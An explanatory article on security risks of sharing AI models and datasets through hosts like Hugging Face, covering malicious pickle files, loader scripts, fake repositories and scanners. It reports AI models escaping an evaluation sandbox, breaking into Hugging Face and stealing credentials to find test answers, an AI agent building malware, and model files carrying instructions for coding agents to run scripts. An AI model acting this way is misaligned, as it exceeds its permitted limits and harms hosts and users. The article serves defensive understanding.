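# Security risks of sharing powerful AI models and datasets when the host is compromised or hostile

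## Models, datasets and the organisations that host them

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) commonly rent computers to train their models, exchange models and data through public websites, and pay other companies to run models for them. Any organisation that stores, distributes or runs a model or dataset for others is a host. A host may be able to read what it holds, change it or cut off access to it, so the security of a shared model depends on its hosts. Intruders can break into an honest host, and a host can itself be hostile or answer to a hostile government. When a developer publishes a powerful model for anyone to download, an adversary can get it without breaking in, which is why people disagree over whether developers should publish the most capable models.

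### Weights, datasets and copies

An AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights. During training, a program works through a very large set of examples and adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. A second, much smaller program runs the finished model by turning a question into numbers, combining them with the weights through many multiplications and additions, and turning the result into text or an image. This smaller program is often a standard one, but the weights are costly to produce. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model without permission. They can also change its behaviour by fine-tuning it, which is a short round of extra training on new examples.

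A model file is expensive to make but easy to carry. The *Models* page on Hugging Face, the main public website for sharing AI models, lists a recent model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with 763 billion weights. At one byte per weight, the file would be about 763 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

A dataset is a collection of examples, such as web text, medical scans or recordings of a robot's movements. Developers train models on some datasets and test them on others. Most downloadable models are only open-weight, meaning that the developer published the weights but not the training data. Users can run such a model but cannot check what it learned from. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Exceptions include a Swiss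 public consortium, which released weights, data and training code together.

Nobody can recall a file once others have copied it. Copying leaves the original in place and takes almost no effort, and no one keeps a register of the copies. Bengio and colleagues note that taking a model down from a website stops many casual users, but anyone who already has the file can keep it or post it elsewhere. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models have "no undo button". Similarly, a developer who finds a flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

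Copies of a model sometimes get more downloads than the original. In late 2026, Hugging Face showed 117,000 downloads for DeepSeek's own upload of that model and 1.38 million for a compressed version by an outside group, ISTA-DASLab. If DeepSeek withdrew its upload, the compressed version would still be available.

### What each host can read, alter and withhold

Four kinds of host matter for security. The developer makes the model and holds the first copy. A repository is a site where people download models and datasets. An inference provider runs a model on its own machines and returns the answers, so its customers never receive the weights. A rented data centre supplies the buildings, power and computers that the other hosts often depend on.

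| Host | Can read | Can alter | Can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights and training data; users' questions too, if it runs the model for them | Weights, data and safeguards | All access, until it publishes the weights |
| Repository | Every file on its servers, private ones included, unless the uploader encrypted it | The files it hands out | Any file or account |
| Inference provider | The weights it runs, its customers' questions and the answers | The model behind the answers, or the answers themselves | Service to any customer |
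| Rented data centre | Potentially whatever its tenants' machines process | The hardware and the lowest layers of software | Power, network and machines |

The table shows what a host could technically do. Contracts, internal controls and encryption all limit this. Encryption protects a stored file well, but a computer normally has to decrypt the weights into its memory before it can run the model, and whoever controls the computer can then access them. Some newer processors keep the working memory encrypted too, which reduces what the data centre's operator can see but requires trusting the chip's maker.

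One company often fills several of these roles. A developer that sells access to its model is its own inference provider, usually in another company's data centre. Hugging Face stores files, runs demonstration apps on its own hardware and passes requests to outside inference providers. A chatbot user may be relying on a chain of three or four companies, and their question may be readable at several points along it.

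Users who download a file from a repository can inspect it, compare it with other people's copies and keep using it if the repository disappears. Customers of an inference provider see only the model's answers, so they have a hard time telling whether the model has changed.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers use these words for the properties that a host can protect or lose.

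Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read or copy a model or dataset. It is lost when an intruder copies unreleased weights from a developer's servers, or when someone uses a stolen password to download patients' scans from a hospital's private folder on a repository.

A model or dataset has integrity if it is exactly what its author published. A model loses its integrity if an attacker inside a repository swaps its weights for a version with a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A dataset loses its integrity if someone relabels a few thousand photographs of stop signs so that models trained on them misidentify the signs. Altering training data in this way is called poisoning.

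Availability means that authorised users can get the model or data when they need it. A clinic whose software depends on one inference provider loses access to the model if that provider stops offering it. If a repository deletes the only public copy of a dataset, other scientists can no longer check the results based on it.

Some of these losses are easier to repair than others. Restoring the service restores availability. Integrity can be restored once someone notices the change and replaces the file with a clean copy, although any model already trained on poisoned data stays affected. Lost confidentiality can't be restored, because the owner has no reliable way to recall copies. Confidentiality and availability also conflict, since every extra copy makes a file harder to lose but easier to steal. A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up their confidentiality completely in exchange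 for very high availability.

Integrity is the one property that a downloader can check directly. An author can compute a fingerprint of a file, a short code that changes if even one weight changes, and the downloader can recompute it and compare. This check offers little protection if the fingerprint sits on the same server as the file, because an intruder can replace both. Authors can avoid this problem by signing the file with a secret key that the host never holds. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists signing among its security features, along with malware scanning. A valid signature proves that the file came from the holder of the key, but not that the holder is honest.

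### Four cases that are easy to confuse

When a malicious uploader uses an honest host, the repository works as it should and distributes exactly the harmful files the uploader provided. Fingerprints and signatures do not help, because the files have not been altered since upload. The host can help protect users by scanning files, removing harmful ones and closing the uploader's account.

In a compromise, the author and the host are both honest, but an attacker has broken into the host. Files may no longer match what their authors uploaded, and the attacker may already have private files. Hugging Face disclosed a breach in July 2026, and OpenAI then said that its own unreleased models had caused it during a test of their hacking abilities, as PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). Signatures made outside the host are valuable in this situation,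 as are the host's efforts to find the intruder and warn users.

An adversary host is hostile itself, or a hostile state can compel it, so there is no intruder to remove and nobody inside who wants to raise the alarm. The host itself produces the logs and security reports that would reveal misconduct. It can also serve clean files to most customers and an altered one to a chosen target. A court order or a change of owner can turn an honest host into an adversary without any visible change in the service.

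In the last case, a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, and an adversary downloads it without any security failure. Better passwords and scanning would not prevent this, because the host is working as intended. The only remaining safeguard is the licence, the legal terms attached to the file, which is hard to enforce. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its open-weight models, yet Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that they were used for Chinese military purposes anyway. Adversaries can also be malicious groups outside any government, which are the concern of Lopez Conte (2026) in *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*.

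Confusing these cases leads to bad remedies. A ban on publishing powerful weights would do nothing about a compromised repository of small, useful models, and perfect security at every repository would not stop a hostile army from downloading a published model. Anyone arguing about the "security risk" of sharing AI has to specify which case they mean.

### From internal use to published weights

Bengio and colleagues list seven degrees of access that developers can choose from, ranging from a model that no outsider can access to the release of weights, data and code with no limits on use. Four broad stages are enough to show how trust changes, and an imaginary model, Heron, can illustrate each one.

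The Heron model has just finished training, and only its developer's engineers use it. Its weights are stored in a rented data centre. The developer has to trust its own employees, the data centre's staff and the suppliers of its chips and software. Outsiders have to trust the developer because they can't examine the model.

Next the developer opens Heron to twenty vetted partners, say banks and power companies that want to find flaws in their own software before criminals do. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in a similar way, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites it as an example of a company withholding a model from the public over cybersecurity concerns. The developer now depends on the partners' employees and on how well they guard their accounts. The weights stay where they were if partners use Heron over a network. But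 a partner that insists on running Heron on its own machines receives the file and becomes a host, and the weights are then only as safe as they are at the partner with the weakest defences.

The developer then starts selling access to Heron over the internet. Anyone with a credit card can send it questions, and the developer no longer knows who its users are. It relies on safeguards (refusals, filters and monitoring) to stop harmful use. It also keeps a good deal of control. According to Zhang, it can still update the filters, revoke a user's access, watch for suspicious patterns or shut the whole system down. But a customer can copy some of Heron's ability by training another model on its answers, a practice called distillation. Customers trust the developer with everything they type. If the developer licenses Heron to outside inference providers, each provider also holds the weights.

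Finally, the developer uploads the weights to a repository. Zhang places the critical boundary here because the developer then loses all of those powers. It can no longer see who uses Heron, and users can remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning. The developer is in effect trusting everyone who will ever download the file, including people it would have refused as customers. It can move Heron from paid access back to internal use in an afternoon, but it cannot reverse publication.

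Users who download published weights must trust the repository to supply the right file and the developer to have hidden nothing in it, but they no longer need an inference provider. A hospital can run Heron on its own computers, so its patients' notes never leave the building. Bengio and colleagues count this control over sensitive data among the benefits of open weights. Publication therefore protects users from hosts that might read their data or withdraw the service, but it exposes everyone else to misuse by anyone who downloads the model. Whether the protection outweighs the risk depends heavily on how much damage the model could do.

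### How much rests on one repository

Most published models pass through Hugging Face. Its catalogue showed 3,192,960 models in late 2026, and the company also reports more than a million public datasets and two million apps. The site has grown quickly since 2025, when it had 13 million users, more than two million models and over 500,000 datasets, according to its spring review of the field (Hugging Face, 2026). Over 30% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had verified accounts.

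Nobody can inspect everything uploaded to Hugging Face by hand. Users added about two million project folders in the first ten months of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the company's autumn figures. That is roughly 6,600 a day. In September about one new folder in seven came from software that identified itself as an AI agent.

Hugging Face found that the 200 most popular models, about 0.01% of the total, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads, while around half of all models had fewer than 200 downloads each. An intruder who could alter a few hundred well-chosen files would therefore reach a very large share of users. But those files probably also get the most scrutiny, so a change to one of them would be more likely to be noticed than a change to an obscure model. Independent developers, many of whom compress or adapt other people's models, accounted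 for 39% of downloads in 2025, so a user often has to trust the stranger who repackaged a model as well as its original author and the site.

In September 2026 the chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), said in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use the site, and promised that it would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia's hardware. Under the deal, users who chose to trust Hugging Face would also be trusting Nvidia, which is already the largest contributor of models and data to the site.

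## Uploaded files that attack the person who loads them

An attacker can open a free account on a repository and upload a harmful file without having to break in. Some model files contain instructions as well as weights, and a computer that loads such a file runs those instructions. They can copy passwords, delete documents or give the attacker control of the machine, often before the model has answered any questions.

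### How a model file can carry a program

A running program keeps a model in memory as connected objects, such as lists of numbers, the names of the layers they belong to and settings. Serialisation converts these objects into a single sequence of bytes so that someone can save them in a file or send them. Loading the file converts the bytes back into objects.

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of the scanners that check model files, describes two ways that file formats store objects. A data-based format has fixed fields, such as a name, a size and a list of numbers, and the loading program accepts nothing else. A code-based format stores instructions that the loading program follows to rebuild the objects. Code-based formats are more flexible because instructions can rebuild almost any object, including kinds that the format's designers never thought of.

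Pickle is a file format that comes with Python, the main programming language of AI. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, a pickle file is basically a stack of instructions that the loading program reads in order. Some instructions supply data. Others fetch a function, a named piece of code already installed on the computer, and run it on that data. A harmless file might call a function that builds an empty model layer and then fill the layer with weights. A pickle file cannot contain a new function, but Python has built-in functions that run any text as a program. An attacker can therefore store a program in the file as text and add an instruction that runs it. The remaining instructions can still rebuild a working model, so the user may not notice the attack.

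Python's developers warn about this in the documentation for the *pickle* module: "Only unpickle data you trust." But PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, saves weights as pickle by default, and people share those files with strangers. Qin and colleagues found pickle files in 929 (9.3%) of the 10,023 popular Hugging Face projects they examined, all created between July 2025 and June 2026. OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM had published some of these files, and the most popular one had 7.2 million downloads a month.

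### Scripts that come with the weights

Standard software can run common model designs, but a developer who invents a new kind of layer has to supply the code for it, usually as a loader script uploaded next to the weights. The user's computer downloads the script and runs it with the user's own access to files and the network. Hugging Face's main software library does this only if the user turns on an option called trust_remote_code.

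*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of 2.1 million Hugging Face projects, or 1.74%. The team checked the code that would run during loading and found plenty of careless programming, but a search for known malware mostly matched unusual file types and other ambiguous signs. Most loader scripts are therefore probably not malicious, but users often misjudge what they are agreeing to. In the online discussions that the team read, many developers believed that the option to allow custom code only let the software read a description of the model.

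Datasets can carry scripts too. *Models Are Codes* (2024) describes how Hugging Face's software ran a dataset's loading script by default whenever a user loaded the dataset. In July 2026, intruders used a malicious dataset to get into Hugging Face's own servers.

Attackers have begun to automate this work. On 24 November 2026, a new account uploaded a fake version of Meta's Llama model with a loader script that stole passwords and access keys. The security company JFrog traced the upload to an AI agent, as ThreatRoundup reports in *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The agent published its own access key and database password when it tested the model on its own machine fourteen seconds after the upload. That day, Hugging Face disabled all thirteen projects involved, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

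### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to replace pickle. A safetensors file starts with a text header of at most 100 megabytes, which lists the blocks of numbers that follow. The format has no place for instructions, so the loading program has none to run. Safetensors was the default format on the site by April 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026).

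The security firm Trail of Bits audited safetensors in 2023 and found no critical flaw that would let a safetensors file run code, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. But Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) lists the tool that converted older files as vulnerable to arbitrary code execution, meaning that an attacker could make it run any program. The tool had to load a pickle file to convert it, and loading the file could run the attacker's code.

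A year later the AI security company HiddenLayer demonstrated the attack on Hugging Face's online conversion service. Anyone could enter the name of a public project, and the service would load its PyTorch file, convert it and offer the owner the new version through an official bot account. HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* describes how the researchers submitted a malicious model that ran their code inside the service, where they could have taken the bot's access key but did not. An attacker with the key could have offered altered models to any project on the site in the bot's name. The researchers also showed, on a test copy, that an intruder could change the service to alter every model it converted afterwards.

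The bot had made 42,657 contributions by then, and Google and Microsoft had accepted some of them. HiddenLayer detected no tampering in the heavily downloaded Google model it used as an example, but it could not rule out that someone had abused the service earlier.

Safetensors protects only the step of reading the weights. A loader script next to the file is as dangerous as before, and so is a page that persuades the user to run malicious code. The surrounding software can also have flaws. In July 2026, Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) disclosed that a malicious model file could run code through one of Hugging Face's libraries. The company has since fixed the flaw. The weights can also contain a backdoor, which no file format can remove.

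An attack in November 2026 used another data-based format, GGUF, which is popular for running models on personal computers. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model projects on the site and found five malicious ones. In two of them, the uploader attached a Windows remote-control program after the last block of numbers, in a part of the file that the usual software does not read. The uploader later changed the chat template, a small script that formats each prompt, so that the model began its replies with a command to unpack and start the program. The other three models contained instructions for AI coding agents to download and run a script. In all five cases, a person or an agent had to carry out the command, because loading the model did not run anything by itself.

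### The fake Privacy Filter

In spring 2026 OpenAI released a model called Privacy Filter. An account named Open-OSS then uploaded a project with the same name, and on 7 May HiddenLayer identified it as malicious. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reconstructs the attack.

The impostor copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's document about the model, adding only an instruction to download the project and run a start-up script. The project reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models in under 18 hours, with 667 likes. Of the accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two patterns typical of automatically generated accounts, such as a first and last name followed by three digits.

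The script displayed fake training output while it fetched a command from a public text-sharing site. The attacker could change that command without touching anything on Hugging Face, so a scan of the project's files would not have shown what the script would do next. On Windows, a chain of downloads ended with an infostealer, a program that collects data and sends it to the attacker. It took browser passwords and login cookies, Discord accounts, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots. On Mac and Linux, the script failed silently.

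Stolen cookies can let an attacker into an account even if the owner uses a second login step. HiddenLayer therefore advised anyone who had run the script on Windows to wipe the computer and replace every password and key stored on it. It also found six projects that another account had uploaded two weeks earlier, with nearly the same script and names similar to those of popular models such as DeepSeek's. Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer reported it.

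### Downloads and victims

Hugging Face's counter showed about 244,000 downloads of the fake Privacy Filter. HiddenLayer considered both the downloads and the likes "almost certainly artificially inflated". An attacker can raise the download count with a program that requests the same file thousands of times, to make the project look popular and therefore trustworthy.

Even a genuine download led to an infection only if the user ran the script on a Windows computer and each later stage worked. The counter doesn't give a reliable maximum either, because a company might download a file once and copy it to fifty machines. Nobody has published a count of the infected computers. The 244,000 figure is therefore poor evidence of how many people the page harmed, though it is good evidence that the page looked popular.

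Düzgün makes the same leap in the title, which counts 2,428 downloads as "victims". The two models with the hidden Windows program accounted for 1,946 of these downloads. But ThreatRoundup notes in *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) that anyone who downloaded them before 26 November got the program without the trigger. Checking the place where the stolen data arrives gives better evidence. JFrog could do this for the fake Llama model, so it knew that no real victim's data had come in.

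### Impersonated and recycled names

People often choose a model by its name, and names are easy to imitate. In October 2026, the company Pluto Security found a large group of fakes of Alibaba's Qwen2 model that used people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reports that one of the most popular fakes contained no AI model at all. Attackers also exploit the reputation of the hosting site. *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes pages that lured people looking for game cheats into installing infostealers.

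An attacker can also take over the name of a genuine model. Programs usually fetch a model by its account name and model name. *Model Namespace Reuse*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that anyone could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account. The new owner could then upload a malicious model under the old model's name, and every program that still requested the original would receive the replacement.

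Moving a model to a new account created a similar opening. Hugging Face redirected requests from the old account to the new one, but the redirection stopped if someone else registered the old account name and uploaded a model with the same title. A user who had carefully checked the original model could then receive a malicious one. SC Media points out that this version is harder to notice because the model is never unavailable. Unit 42 found models with abandoned names in Google's and Microsoft's catalogues, and its demonstrations reached the underlying cloud systems, according to OODA Loop's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products*.

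### What the large scans counted

The most quoted figures on dangerous models come from Protect AI, a security company that scans files for Hugging Face. Its *4M Models Scanned* reports that by 1 April 2025 the company had examined 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million projects and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models, or about seven per affected model. The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) repeated the figures but described the four million model versions as four million models.

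The scan does not support that headline. Protect AI flags any ability to run code "regardless of intent", because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. A harmless model with an unusual layer can therefore count as an issue, just like a model that steals passwords. This policy makes sense for a cautious company deciding what to allow on its network, but the total mostly measures how many files could carry an attack.

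Scanners flag far more files than turn out to be malicious. JFrog (2025) re-examined every model that Hugging Face had marked "unsafe" after pickle scanning and judged more than 96% of them harmless. JFrog was promoting its own scanner at the time, but Qin and colleagues also found that all 21 files labelled "unsafe" in their sample were harmless. Their sample contained only popular projects, where an attack is less likely to go unnoticed for long.

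Searches for actual attacks have found few. JFrog flagged about 100 worrisome models in 2024, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, and Düzgün found five in 2026. Neither search covered every method of attack, so the true total is unknown, but it is probably a small fraction of Protect AI's 51,700. Applying JFrog's 96% to Protect AI's total would not give a better estimate, because the two companies examined different sets of flagged files.

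### Why scanners over-report and miss attacks

A typical scanner checks the functions that a pickle file calls against a list of dangerous or approved ones. But harmless and malicious files often call the same functions. For example, many ordinary object-detection models use a function that attackers also use. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 697 harmless files, or about 25%. Another scanner, Fickling, flagged almost all 697.

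Because attacks are rare, even a scanner with a modest error rate raises more false alarms than real ones. Suppose that a site holds 100,000 pickle files and 100 of them are malicious. A scanner that catches all 100 but also flags 25% of the harmless files raises about 25,000 false alarms, so only one alarm in 250 is real. Qin and colleagues built a scanner that wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless files in their tests. On the same site, it would still raise about seven false alarms for every real attack. JFrog counted more than 28,000 models marked "suspicious", one of them with three million downloads a month, and warned that users learn to ignore the label.

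Scanners also miss real attacks, in some cases because they cannot open a file that the user's software can. Qin and colleagues tried three scanners on seven files packaged in unusual ways, and none could read any of them. Attackers have used this weakness. The security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models that PickleScan had missed, as CyberScoop reports in *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*.

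Attackers can also upload a file that contains nothing harmful but downloads the harmful part later. JFrog describes a model marked safe that downloaded a second, malicious model as it loaded. Scanners can also miss harmful loader scripts, because several of those used by Hugging Face concentrate on model files. The site gave no warning about the AI agent's second fake model, which had no weights.

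### What hosts and downloaders can each do

Only the host can see every upload, close an account, or retire a name. Siddiq and colleagues compared how five repositories handled these duties as of October 2025.

| Repository | Who can publish | Automatic malware scan | Warnings to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Anyone; badges mark verified organisations | Yes | Labels on files and notices on pages |
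| ModelScope | Anyone | None documented | Only after download |
| OpenCSG | Anyone | None documented | None documented |
| PyTorch Hub | Anyone | None documented | A question before code runs |
| OpenMMLab | Contributors whose work a maintainer has reviewed | None documented | None documented |

None of the five fully isolated custom code while it ran. Human review is the strictest approach here, but OpenMMLab had only 16 projects to review, while Hugging Face receives thousands a day. Its verified badges confirm an organisation's identity but don't show that anyone has checked its files. A badge could still have helped against the fake Privacy Filter, since users could have looked for OpenAI's own account. Hugging Face can also remove files. It disabled the five malicious GGUF models, but a copy of one was still available on another site, Ollama (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on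 Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*).

Hugging Face leaves the final check to the user, according to its documentation. The simplest precaution is to choose safetensors files and keep custom code switched off. People who need a pickle file can use a restricted loader, which runs only approved functions, but such loaders can also block safe files. Qin and colleagues cite a test in which one of them, PickleBall, blocked 51 of 252 harmless models.

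Isolation protects users even when they misjudge a file. They can open it on a separate machine, or in a sealed-off part of one, that has no stored passwords or internet connection. Malicious code then has little to steal and no way to send it out. Without a connection, the script in the fake Privacy Filter could not have fetched its first command.

Users can also pin a model, which means requesting one exact version by its unique identifier instead of whatever currently has the model's name. OODA Loop reports that security experts recommend this, along with keeping a copy in storage that the user controls. Pinning protects against recycled names and later changes, such as the new chat template in the GGUF attack. It does not help if the chosen version was malicious from the start, and if a script fetches a command from another website, that command can still change.

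## When the host itself is broken into

A malicious upload usually harms only the people who open it, but an intruder inside the repository could in principle change any file there, including models that people have used safely for years. The main public example is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which began when the company's own servers opened a malicious upload.

### From one dataset to the internal network

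Hugging Face's servers read uploaded datasets, partly so that visitors can search them without downloading anything. A malicious dataset made one of these servers run an intruder's commands, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The server held credentials, the passwords and digital keys that systems use to log in to one another. The intruder took them and moved on to several clusters (groups of connected machines) elsewhere in the company.

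The intruder was an AI agent, a program in which AI models carry out long tasks without a person approving each step. Hugging Face cut the agent off on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July, still not knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI first noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, according to its technical report. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the models were its own, and that they had left their test environment during an evaluation and were looking for the answers to their test.

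Investigators recovered 17,613 of the agent's actions. The technology company noze breaks them down by day in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Preparation outside Hugging Face |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Entry into Hugging Face's systems and spread between clusters |
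| 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, trying to keep access, cleaning up |

The agent spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face, starting on a Saturday. Forlini reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) that most of its actions failed, but it could follow a failed attempt with another very quickly. Its biggest success came from a stolen credential for a shared internal account, which Hugging Face had accidentally given administrator rights. That one credential gave it access to several clusters at once.

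In its first statement, Hugging Face credited AI-assisted sorting of security alerts with exposing the break-in. But according to noze's account of the company's fuller report of 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), several monitoring systems had raised alerts that did not get a high enough priority, and nobody put them together while the attack was going on.

### What the agent read and what it could have changed

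The agent opened five datasets and no other customer content, according to the summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The datasets' names and files suggested a connection to the test the models were taking. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* explains that Hugging Face first used stronger language about answer keys, then withdrew it on 30 July. The agent also read technical records of searches people had made in datasets.

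Rob Lee helped write an industry post-mortem of the incident. In an article for SANS, a security training organisation, he writes that Hugging Face said no user data was taken. That statement is too reassuring, because the five datasets belonged to customers.

The agent got much further into the company's own systems.

| Part of Hugging Face | What the agent could do | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
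| Source code | Read a small set of internal projects; it also obtained permission to make changes | No unauthorised changes |
| Software packages and system images | Possibly alter them by changing the source code first | Published copies matched their expected hashes |
| Database behind dataset search | Read it | No writes or bulk copying in the records they examined |
| Stored credentials | Use several service credentials and open one store of 136 keys | Hugging Face's controls had blocked 84 other operations |
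| Public models, datasets and apps | No confirmed access beyond the five datasets | No evidence of tampering |

Hugging Face's internal systems used one of the stolen keys to sign identity passes. With that key, the agent could issue its own passes, which those systems accepted as genuine.

### Rebuilding the machines

Hugging Face closed the weakness in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials so that the agent's copies no longer worked. It began replacing other credentials as a precaution and advised users to replace their own access keys. It also changed its alert system so that serious warnings reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

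Lee reports that, by Hugging Face's account, the team rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, well beyond the machines that the agent had certainly taken over. The agent had scattered test code that the team could not distinguish from rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), which published the post-mortem, also recommends rebuilding from copies known to be good, because an AI agent can leave misleading traces that investigators would waste time trying to explain. Hugging Face's team analyzed the logs with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, after hosted models refused to help.

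### What "no evidence of tampering" can establish

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or apps. This is reassuring only to the extent that the investigators were likely to notice tampering if it had happened.

As a hypothetical example, suppose there is a 10% chance that an intruder with this much access altered something. If investigators would notice 95% of alterations and they find none, the chance falls to about 0.6%. If they would notice only half, it falls to about 5%. If they could not have noticed any, it stays at 10%.

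This search seems to have been a good one. Investigators had many of the agent's own logs, a record that victims of a break-in rarely get. Hugging Face retrieved them from an outside machine that the agent had used as a base. The logs also suggest that the agent was not trying to damage anything. An employee who worked on the report told Forlini that whenever the agent sent the cloud system a destructive command, it asked only for a simulation.

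Source code is also fairly easy to check. The usual software for managing code stores each change with a hash, the kind of fingerprint described earlier, and includes the previous record's hash in each new record. Rewriting an old change therefore alters every later hash, and the company's records no longer match the copies on its engineers' computers. A new change made through a stolen account is harder to spot, because it looks normal until someone realises that the account's owner didn't make it. But the agent reached only a few projects and had only a few days, so people could review the changes one by one. Investigators found a proposed change that the agent had submitted to test the automatic build system.

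The check on published software packages is useful only alongside the check on source code. A matching hash shows that nobody replaced a package after Hugging Face built it. If the agent had altered the source code before the build, the company would have built a harmful package and recorded its hash as the expected one. The expected hashes also have to come from somewhere the intruder could not change them.

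Other facts weaken the claim. The agent disguised its traffic, and a simple scan of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets a later, better scan recovered. The total of 17,613 covers only the actions investigators could recover, and the agent spent part of its last day cleaning up. The finding that it wrote nothing to the database applies to the machines investigators examined. *Plain English* similarly notes that a finding that no unauthorised package went out does not mean the agent lacked the access to make one.

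Hugging Face was also investigating itself, although with help from outside specialists. OpenAI separately hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the models had done on both companies' networks. As of late July, noze still considered independent confirmation an open question.

Anyone who downloaded a model before 9 July can check part of the claim by comparing their copy with the same version on the site today. Popular models have thousands of such copies, and nobody has reported a mismatch that points to the July break-in. The agent is therefore unlikely to have altered a widely used model, though the evidence is weaker for models that few people had downloaded.

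The same statement would be less reliable if a patient government hacker had broken in. Someone who wanted to plant a backdoor would have good reason to change a single file, erase the logs and leave. The investigators would probably not have the attacker's records either.

### Two warnings in 2024

In April 2024 the cloud security company Wiz reported that it had uploaded a malicious model to Hugging Face and run commands on the machines that served it. Its researchers could then have reached other customers' private models. Hugging Face worked with Wiz to fix the flaws. At the end of May, Hugging Face disclosed that someone had gained unauthorised access to Spaces, its service for demonstration apps, and might have read credentials that app owners had stored there.

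Hugging Face then tightened its management of stored keys and encouraged users to switch to fine-grained access tokens, according to Secure Blink. A token is a long password for programs. A fine-grained token gives access only to the projects its owner selects, so a thief who steals one from an app can do less damage.

These changes protected users' credentials better than Hugging Face's own. In 2026 an uploaded file again ran commands on one of the company's machines, and the intruder again found credentials there that gave access to more of the system. Wiz's researchers had obtained some of the credentials they used from a cloud service that issues them to machines. According to noze, Hugging Face blocked its cluster's ordinary programs from reaching that service only after the July break-in.

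### Why a break-in at one repository matters so much

An altered file on Hugging Face could spread without anyone choosing to download it, because many programs fetch whatever version of a model currently has the right name. Hinds and Kammel, in *Silent Injection*, searched 50,000 leading open-source projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and found 1,668 that used Hugging Face's Transformers library. About 99% of the projects they analysed were set up so that someone could substitute a model without warning. This figure measures careless settings and isn't evidence that anyone had attacked these projects.

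Hugging Face's own software is an even more attractive target than the models the company hosts. A cautious developer may load only safetensors files, which cannot run code, but still needs software to read them. If that software is Hugging Face's library and an intruder has altered it, the developer's computer runs the intruder's code. The finding that published packages had not changed was therefore at least as important as the finding about models.

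Spreading models across more repositories would limit the damage from any single break-in, but would not clearly make users safer overall. If one repository with a 5% chance of a serious break-in each year were replaced by ten equal ones with the same chance, the average damage would stay the same, because each would hold a tenth of the files. The chance of at least one break-in a year would rise from 5% to about 40%, though each break-in would affect far fewer people. Smaller hosts might also have weaker defences, as Siddiq and colleagues' comparison of malware scanning suggests.

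A large host can also afford a security team that works through the weekend, and it can fix a flaw for everybody at once. Most of its users would probably lose that protection if they moved to a small repository. They can stay on Hugging Face but depend on it less by keeping their own copies of important models and checking files in a way that does not require trusting the host. *Position* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) argues that the way people share models carries several serious risks, including attackers replacing them, and examines digital signatures as a remedy.

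### How hashes, signatures and public logs work

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a number usually written as 64 letters and digits. It is designed so that an attacker who wants a harmful file with the same hash as a given model can do no better than guess, which would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

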